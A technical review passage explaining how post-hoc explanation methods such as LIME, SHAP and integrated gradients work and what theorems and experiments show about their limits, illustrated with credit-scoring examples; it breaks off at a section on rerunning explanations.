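# The limits of post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

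## What a post-hoc explanation is and how the main methods compute one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces once training is over. The method leaves the model alone. It feeds the model inputs, or works from the model's derivatives, and turns the results into something a person can take in, usually a short list of factors with a number beside each. The two best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to the count in a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

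People need post-hoc methods for black-box models, such as deep neural networks, which have so many parameters and non-linear steps that nobody can trace how an input leads to an output. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, needs no separate method because a reader can follow the tree's branches.

One explanation rarely suits everybody. For example, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, describe a customer whom a bank's model classifies as a likely defaulter. The customer asks the manager why, but the manager has only the model's output and can't answer. The customer wants to know which features (input variables of the model, such as income or a past default) counted against the application. They probably also want to know what to change before applying again, which is a separate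 question.

The bank's developers want to catch a model that relies on accidental correlations before it is deployed, because such a model scores well in testing but fails in use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions, for example, a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A supervisor cares less about one customer than about whether the bank understands the model and whether the model discriminates.

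Some of these questions call for a local explanation, which covers one output for one case. Others call for a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across a population. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, assigns global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. A feature that matters a lot for one applicant may matter little across the population, and vice versa.

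Researchers often judge explanations by their fidelity and stability. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when something that should not matter, such as the random seed, changes. The two are independent. For example, a method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be wrong whenever the model had relied on something else.

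### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Its premise is that a complicated function may be nearly straight close to a single point, so a simple linear model can approximate it there. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case using features a person can understand, which are the presence or absence of words for a text, or of patches of similar pixels for an image. They then compute the explanation in four steps.

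1. Sample. LIME makes altered copies of the case by switching some of these components off at random. It deletes a word, greys out a patch, or replaces a value in a table.
2. Query. It runs the black box on every altered copy and records the output.
3. Weight. Each copy receives a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ is a setting called the kernel width. Close copies count for more.
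4. Fit. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the pattern of components switched on and off. Errors on heavily weighted copies cost most, and a limit K on the number of components keeps the result short. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the last step picks the simple model g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, subject to the limit K. Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, z′ is its on/off pattern and π(z) is its weight.

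The user must choose the components, what "off" means, the number of copies, the measure of distance, the kernel width and K. Software supplies defaults, but these also affect the explanation. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the standard implementation for tables, which is the one a lender would use. It divides each numerical feature into four bins holding equal shares of the data, draws 5,000 altered copies, and reports results in the form "income between these two values lowered the score". It measures distance by counting the features that fall in a different bin from the applicant's. An income a few pounds from the applicant's therefore counts as different if it falls in another bin, while a much more distant income in the same bin counts as identical.

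The same implementation draws each feature separately. If income and loan size rise together in the real data, they won't in the copies, and LIME will run the model on combinations of the two that real applicants would almost never have.

Kernel width is the most awkward setting because it defines what "local" means. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian variant of LIME, states that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings and that changing them can easily reverse an explanation.

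LIME can still reveal that a model relies on the wrong features. In one of the original demonstrations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A developer who saw that would stop trusting the accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. A list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone is spread across all the patches. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no sparse linear model will be faithful to it. How well the linear model fits the altered copies gives an estimate of how serious this second problem is.

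### SHAP and the missing feature

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) builds on the game-theory problem of dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

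For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i, so φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i arrives.

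The formula is appealing because, as Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953, it is the only rule that meets four conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) restates them: the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and when games are combined, their shares combine in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the result to feature attribution, the kind of explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. The first condition becomes completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline, the reference case or data set used for comparison. For a simple linear model whose features are independent, SHAP multiplies each feature's coefficient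 by the feature's distance from its average. If a credit score rises by 2 points per £1,000 of income, an applicant on £30,000 in a population averaging £38,000 gets −16 points for income.

Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because a model with 20 features has just over a million possible sets, and each further feature doubles the number. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose approximation in Lundberg and Lee's paper, runs the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME on a sample of the sets, but with different weights. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features go missing, whereas KernelSHAP gives high weight to sets that are nearly full or nearly empty. With four features, for example, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. These weights make the fit return Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a later algorithm, uses the structure of decision trees to compute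 the values exactly and quickly for tree-based models.

We still need to define v(S) for a model. A team can work without one of its employees, but a credit model needs a number in the income field. SHAP therefore has to replace a "missing" feature with a substitute value, which can be chosen in several ways.

The simplest method is to give missing features the values of a single baseline case, while present features keep the applicant's values. Chen, Covert and colleagues show a problem with the popular baseline of all zeros. They use a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, and explain its output for one man. When men are coded 0 and women 1, the baseline is male, and the man's gender receives an attribution of 0. When the codes are swapped and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, the baseline is female, and his gender receives −10.

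The marginal version of SHAP replaces the single baseline with a data set. It draws the missing values from real cases, regardless of the known values, and averages the outputs. This is equivalent to computing the attributions with each case as the baseline and averaging them. The conditional version draws the missing values only from cases that resemble the applicant on the known features, so if the applicant's known salary is high, the missing savings value comes from other high earners. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ considerably.

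Marginal and conditional SHAP can explain the same prediction differently. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Half the population has both features at 0 and half has both at 1. For a person with both at 1, the output is 1/2 above average. Marginal SHAP attributes all of that 1/2 to x₁ and none to x₂, because the model never uses x₂. Conditional SHAP attributes 1/4 to each feature, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁.

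Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version, but because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated it by assuming the features are independent, which yields the marginal version. Researchers have argued about which version to use ever since. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the marginal version on causal grounds, saying it correctly describes what happens when someone sets an input to a new value, and argues against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version needs a further model of how the features relate, and the marginal version tests the black box on combinations of features unlike anything in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) again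 advises against the conditional version, because it infers causation from correlation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features of some 25,000 Americans, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. The conditional result would mislead a refused applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to, but it could help a supervisor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a forbidden characteristic from its correlates.

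The same paper includes a test on loans from the lending site LendingClub. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, reset them to the population average one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. Risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was a logistic regression. In that kind of model, a feature's marginal attribution equals the change in log odds from resetting the feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. The argument behind the test is still sound, because applicants can't get a loan by changing a feature that the model ignores.

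### Gradients and counterfactuals

For neural networks, the gradient gives an explanation with less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature rises slightly, and software for training networks computes it anyway. The plain gradient describes the model's behavior only very close to one case, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no importance, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Likewise, if a credit score stopped rising above a certain income, the method would assign income no importance for applicants above that level.

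Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In practice, a computer samples 20 to 300 points along the line. Because the line passes through the sloping part of the function, the flat end no longer hides the feature's effect. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so they also satisfy completeness.

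Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and case (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". They also offered proofs that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples to those claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies four replacement sets of conditions that each identify integrated gradients uniquely within a class of methods.

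A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, rather than dividing credit for the decision among the input's features. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a customer who learns that the bank would have approved the mortgage if average debt had been 15% lower, and suggest that laypeople may find this more appropriate than a technical account. A program finds such a change by searching for the nearest input on the other side of the decision boundary. Its designers must choose how to compare £1,000 of income with one year of employment, and whether the search may alter things the customer cannot, such as age. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose using these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones.

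### Global tools

A developer or supervisor who wants to see how the whole model behaves can use other methods. Partial dependence, for example, shows the average effect of one feature on the model's output. To draw the curve for income, the developer sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs, then repeats this for £25,000 and so on. Because each point is an average, the curve can hide effects that run in opposite directions for different people.

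Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. To test income, the method shuffles that column so that each applicant receives somebody else's income, runs the model again, and measures how far its accuracy drops. A larger drop means that accuracy depended more on income, but the drop does not show whether high income helps or hurts an applicant.

Mean absolute SHAP combines local explanations into a global ranking of features. Each feature's score is the average of its absolute SHAP values across all cases, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Chen, Janizek and colleagues ranked genes this way in a study of simulated drug responses. The ranking resembles one based on permutation importance, but permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy and so requires the true outcomes, whereas SHAP uses only the model's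 outputs. If a model relies heavily on a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy, that feature will have a high mean absolute SHAP value but little or no permutation importance.

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that feature importance and SHAP were the most common explanation methods used by British financial firms.

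### One prediction worked by hand

A model simple enough to compute by hand shows how much an explanation depends on the baseline. Its output is f = x₁ × x₂, and the case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey use this example to show that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

To compute Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0), we first find the output for each combination of features. The output is 0 × 0 = 0 with both features missing, 1 × 0 = 0 with only x₁ present, 0 × 1 = 0 with only x₂ present, and 1 × 1 = 1 with both present. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes 0, and the second contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

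If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a "missing" x₁ takes the value 1, the same value it has in the case being explained, so adding it never changes the output. Adding x₂ raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so the Shapley values become 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The model and the case are unchanged, and so is the total to divide, because the output is 0 at both baselines. Integrated gradients gives the same values as the Shapley method at each baseline, with one half for each feature from (0, 0), and 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ from (1, 0).

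The plain gradient uses no baseline. The derivative of x₁ × x₂ is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). Its entries sum to 2 although the output is 1, because gradients are rates of change and need not add up to the output.

LIME gives a value between the Shapley value and the gradient. Suppose that turning a feature off sets it to 0, each of the four on/off patterns enters the fit once, and the explanation can use any number of features. The weighted fit then gives both features the coefficient 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. This coefficient approaches 1/2, the Shapley value for the baseline (0, 0), as the kernel widens, and 1, the gradient, as it narrows. At σ = 1 it is about 0.73.

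| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | How should the features share the rise from a case that has neither? |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | How should they share the rise from a case that already has x₁? |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output rise if one feature goes up slightly? |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Which straight-line model fits best when near copies count most? |

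A counterfactual needs a decision as well as an output, so suppose the bank lends only when f is at least 2. The nearest approved case, in straight-line distance, has both features at about 1.41. If only one feature can change, the nearest approved case has either feature at 2 and the other unchanged. Neither counterfactual follows from any row of the table.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises this pattern. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the black box with a linear model. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood over which they approximate and in how they score the fit. Each therefore measures something different about the same prediction. For example, an applicant told that income contributed nothing to a refusal needs to know whose income the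 method compared with theirs.

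## What has been proved about the limits of feature attribution

Han and colleagues proved, for the framework that unites the eight methods they studied, that no linear explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the black-box model is itself linear. Other researchers have proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to show whether raising a feature raises the output, and that a feature the decision did not depend on can receive the largest Shapley value. These proofs assume one fixed model and exact attributions, so sampling error and unlucky training runs do not cause the failures. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers a separate problem that arises when developers retrain a model on correlated features.

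### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

In Han and colleagues' framework, a neighbourhood is a way of making altered copies of a case. LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random sets of features, while occlusion switches them off one at a time. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole case towards zero. SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to every feature and averages the gradient over many such copies.

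Let f be the black box and G the set of simple models that can serve as explanations. No model in G matches f on every possible input, and d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve across all inputs. Suppose the error of an explanation g* from G stays below some small ε throughout one neighbourhood of the case. Then, by the theorem, the case has another neighbourhood where the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

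The proof uses a new neighbourhood, the straight line from the case to the input where g* is furthest from f, out of all possible inputs. The largest error g* makes on this line is therefore the largest it makes anywhere, and no model in G has a largest error below d(f, G).

For example, suppose f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, and the case is x = 1. The tangent 2x − 1 is within 0.01 of f when x is within 0.1 of the case, but it is off by as much as 1 if the neighbourhood extends to x = 2. The best single line for the whole range is 2x − 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5, so d(f, G) = 0.5.

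The "no free lunch" theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. The new neighbourhood can extend far from the case, and a lender who cares about income changes of £2,000 is unaffected if the explanation fails at £500,000. When f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can pick the best explanation before saying which changes to the input matter. Once the neighbourhood and the way of scoring errors are fixed, the matching method returns the best explanation.

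Han and colleagues also offer a rule, model recovery, for choosing a method. If the black box is a simple model of the same kind as the explanation, the method should return that model. For continuous features, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and a variant of LIME that uses continuous noise pass. For on/off features, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass. For features with several discrete values, such as number of dependants, none of the eight methods passes. Switching a continuous feature on and off tests only two of its values, which can hide a large effect. For example, if the output is sin(wx) and the applicant's x makes wx a multiple of π, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off.

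The rule assumes a particular purpose for explanations. On a linear model with continuous features, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they fail the rule. But someone who asks how many points income contributed to a score wants that product, because the weight alone would only show how fast the score rises with income.

In one experiment, they explained 100 life-expectancy predictions from a neural network trained on World Health Organization data. They then altered the features that each method had ranked least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A developer who compares methods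 this way can therefore determine which ones win by choosing how to alter the features.

### Why an attribution may not show the effect of a change

Han and colleagues' theorem does not rule out that SHAP or integrated gradients reliably answer the questions people usually ask about one case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers two such questions. The first, about recourse, is whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. The second, about spurious features, is whether the output depends at all on something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

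Their result covers every method that satisfies both linearity and completeness, the summing condition defined earlier. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

For a model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the feature's attribution at f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between 0 and 1.

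| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(z) = z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| f₂(z) = 3z up to 0.5, then 2 − z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| f₃(z) = 1 − z up to 0.5, then z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The models f₁ and f₂ get the same attribution, but raising the feature raises the output of f₁ and lowers that of f₂. Near the case being explained, f₃ behaves exactly like f₁, yet its attribution is 0. An applicant told that income contributed nothing might reasonably stop trying to earn more, which would be a mistake under f₃.

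Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, for any behaviour within a distance δ of the case and any number as the attribution, there is a model that has both. They build this model by keeping the chosen behaviour within δ and adjusting the function outside that window until its average on the baseline gives the chosen attribution. With many features, the same construction works using a model that responds only to the feature in question, because linearity lets the one-feature calculation apply there too.

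They state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user wants to decide between two behaviours near the case, such as "rising" (the null hypothesis) and "falling" (the alternative). The user sees the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the hypothesis. The main theorem is

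specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the attribution and rejected the null hypothesis 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so guessing reaches the bound. No rule does better, because f₁ and f₂ both have an attribution of 1 in the table, and any rule must therefore treat them alike. A user who answers "rising" 90% of the time is right 90% of the time for f₁ and 10% for f₂.

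Bilodeau and colleagues quote a published study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The study's conclusion may still be true, but the Shapley values alone don't establish it, as f₃ shows. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had earlier proved a narrower result, which Bilodeau and colleagues discuss. They showed that recourse can fail near a model's decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. The newer theorem applies to any case.

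### The two assumptions and what they exclude

The first assumption is easy to meet. The feature must have a continuous range of possible values around the case, and the baseline must put some weight inside that range but outside the window. If the baseline is the training data, one suitable training example is enough.

The second assumption is that the models the user cannot rule out include functions that show the behaviour in question inside the window and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, are piecewise linear and can represent such functions if they are large enough. Linear models cannot, because their slope is the same everywhere. A user who knows that a model is linear can find the slope by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline.

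Partial knowledge of the model helps with only some questions. Suppose the lender guarantees that its score never falls as income rises. This excludes f₂, so the user knows the direction of any effect. But a score that climbs from 0 to 1 by z = 0.5 and then stays flat also gets an attribution of 1, so the applicant still can't tell whether more income would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the plain gradient can have perfect specificity and sensitivity when the changes to the input are small enough. Even then, complete and linear methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing, because a baseline far from the input being explained still affects them.

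The theorem is a worst-case result, so a rule fails if it is wrong about a single model in the class, even one that no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. When n = 2 and the baseline averages zero, the figure is about 29% to 31%. Their proposition restricts only the average of xⁿ on the baseline, but it also needs some condition on the average of x. If the baseline is a single case at x = 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time, because a baseline close to the case makes the attribution nearly a local measurement.

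### How SHAP and integrated gradients did on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 to see whether ordinary training avoids the awkward models. They used eight standard data sets, five of them tables, including one on credit approval, and three of them image collections. They trained ten neural networks on each data set with different random seeds and drew 20 test cases. For each numerical feature, they made 20 copies of the case, changing that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies to find the true answer. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature was raised or when it was lowered. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample.

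SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the images. Windows between 1% and 50% of the feature's range gave similar results.

In the recourse experiment, Bilodeau and colleagues took an attribution above some threshold as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even on a linear model. In the linear credit score described earlier, the applicant with below-average income got −16 points for income, although earning more would raise the score. The theorem covers users who correct for this, but the experiment doesn't. The problem may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better with every baseline feature at its minimum than with every feature at its average. An applicant's value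 can't be below the minimum, so the sign of the attribution at least matches the average slope along the path from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues defend their rule by pointing to published applications that use it, so the experiment does show that a common practice is unreliable.

Two other details limit how far the results apply to a lender. All the models were neural networks, not tree-based models, and the version of LIME that did well added continuous noise to the features, unlike the standard implementation for tabular data.

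### Shapley values for features that made no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva (2023) use formal logic to object to Shapley values, without relying on slight changes to a feature. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, however the other features vary. A sufficient set is an "abductive explanation" if no feature can be dropped from it without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

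Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features, which we can restate as a credit score. The bank scores every existing customer at 1. It scores new customers at 1.5 if they have savings and −0.5 if they don't. The four combinations of customer status and savings are equally common, so the average score is 0.75. An applicant who is an existing customer with savings scores 1. Being an existing customer guarantees that score, so this applicant's savings are irrelevant to it.

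The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can arrive.

- If customer status arrives first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and savings then add nothing.
- If savings arrive first, they raise the average from 0.75 to 1.25, and customer status then lowers it to 1.

Customer status therefore contributes 0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other, for a Shapley value of 0. Savings contribute 0 and 0.5, for a Shapley value of 0.25. SHAP thus attributes the entire difference from the average score to savings, although the applicant would have received the same score with no savings. Using conditional instead of marginal SHAP would not change this result, because the two features are independent here.

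An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a classifier with four on/off features that outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Turning on any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ would change it to 1, while turning on x₁ would keep it at 0 whatever the values of the other features. Yet x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others get −0.120 each. This happens because half of all possible inputs have x₁ = 1, where the output is always 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

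They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 12%, a relevant feature had a value of exactly zero for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across the roughly one million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 105,000, or one in ten. An irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in only about one in 630. The functions also aren't a sample of what lenders or hospitals use, because every possible truth table is given equal weight.

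Later work removed some of the restrictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes counterexamples with continuous features and outputs, including smooth models whose output never changes faster than a fixed rate. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

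*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a Shapley value of zero for a crucial feature would mislead a decision-maker under any interpretation. This is its reply to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things and so need not agree. The paper also points out that early advocates of Shapley explanations promised that a feature would get a value of zero if it had no influence on the prediction.

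The counterexamples refute a common reading of SHAP, not Shapley's theorem. The bank example breaks none of Shapley's conditions. His rule that a player who never changes anything gets zero applies only if the feature makes no difference to any group, and savings do matter among new customers. A developer studying how the model treats savings across the whole population would want them to count. But the existing customer wants to know what determined their own score, and for that purpose the ranking is reversed.

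Another defence of SHAP rests on its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote the argument that SHAP has contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and that researchers had cited its founding paper more than 34,000 times by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. Citations don't refute a counterexample, but a discovery that researchers later confirmed by other means doesn't depend on the SHAP values having been right.

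### A repaired Shapley value and its cost

In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues proposed repairing SHAP by keeping Shapley's formula but changing v(S), the value assigned to each set of features S. Standard SHAP sets v(S) to an average output. The repaired version sets it to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. For a numerical output, the user chooses how large a difference still counts as the same prediction. They prove that a feature's repaired score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

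In the bank example, customer status guarantees the score by itself, so it gets 1 and savings get 0. In the example with four features, the only abductive explanation is x₂, x₃ and x₄ together, so each of them gets 1/3 and x₁ gets 0.

The repaired scores lose some properties that people use SHAP for. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. They sum to 1 instead of to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, so they are not complete in the sense used above. A set of features also counts as a guarantee only if it settles the decision for every combination of the other features. A set that settles it for 999 out of 1,000 combinations is treated the same as one that settles nothing, even if no applicant has ever had the remaining combination.

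The new scores are also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva predicted this in 2023 for a class of logic circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are fast to calculate. Computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also reveal which features are relevant, and finding that out is NP-complete for those circuits. An efficient algorithm for such a score would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 2024 paper confirmed that the repaired scores are NP-hard to compute for the same class. It also offers a partial fix that takes less computation, which replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no value for whether the prediction stays the same before running SHAP. On six small decision trees, this removed all 43 of the misrankings that SHAP had produced, but it is not guaranteed to work.

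As of April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still had no polynomial-time algorithm for the repaired scores. Their tool, nuSHAP, approximates these scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so a set of features passes if no case in the sample contradicts it. This can be much weaker than the full guarantee. For example, income alone passes if the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income.

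They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.05 on one of the larger tables and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but this doesn't fit their smaller data sets, where the average reached 0.84 and 0.70. Low overlap also doesn't show which tool is wrong unless one already accepts relevance as the standard.

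### Querying the model directly

Anyone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. In the table of one-feature models, one query at 1.1 distinguishes f₁ from f₂. In the bank example, two queries show that removing the savings leaves the score at 1, while making the applicant a new customer raises it to 1.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove how well it can work for detecting a spurious feature. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect any change in output of at least ε within a distance δ. The user draws n random values of the feature from that range and runs the model on each. If the model ignores the feature, no query shows a change, so specificity is 1. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it can't return to its old value immediately,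 so there is a stretch of values on which a query would reveal something. The theorem gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries detect it 92% of the time. The chance per query halves if the largest change falls at the edge of the range, because half of the inputs that would reveal it then lie outside. The user also needs to know L. If the output could change 100 times as fast, a 90% detection rate would take about 575 queries. Knowing L wouldn't help SHAP or integrated gradients, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with a limited rate of change.

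Varying one feature at a time can miss effects that need several changes at once. If a customer has two past defaults and either is enough for a refusal, removing only one does not change the decision, so the user has to try removing both. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model runs would give a sensitivity above 90%, for changes of 5% in the pixels and 1% in the output.

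A user who queries the model directly must also specify which features may change, by how much, and what happens to the rest. Like LIME's altered copies, the queries may test the model on customers who don't exist. The applicant often can't run these queries, because the lender has the model.

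## Experiments that repeat or slightly change an explanation of a fixed model

The explanation of a decision can change even when the model does not. Rerunning LIME or KernelSHAP can produce a different list of reasons because each run draws new random samples. A small change in the applicant's income, a different encoding of age, or a different kernel width can also change the list. If two runs with the same model, applicant and settings disagree, at least one explanation is wrong, because the correct explanation has not changed. Disagreement after one of the other three changes is weaker evidence of error, because the change may alter the correct explanation.

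### Rerunning the same explanation

LIME makes new altered copies of the case on every run, so its coefficients vary. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies, n, grows. For linear models, their bound on the error is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of copies halves the bound.

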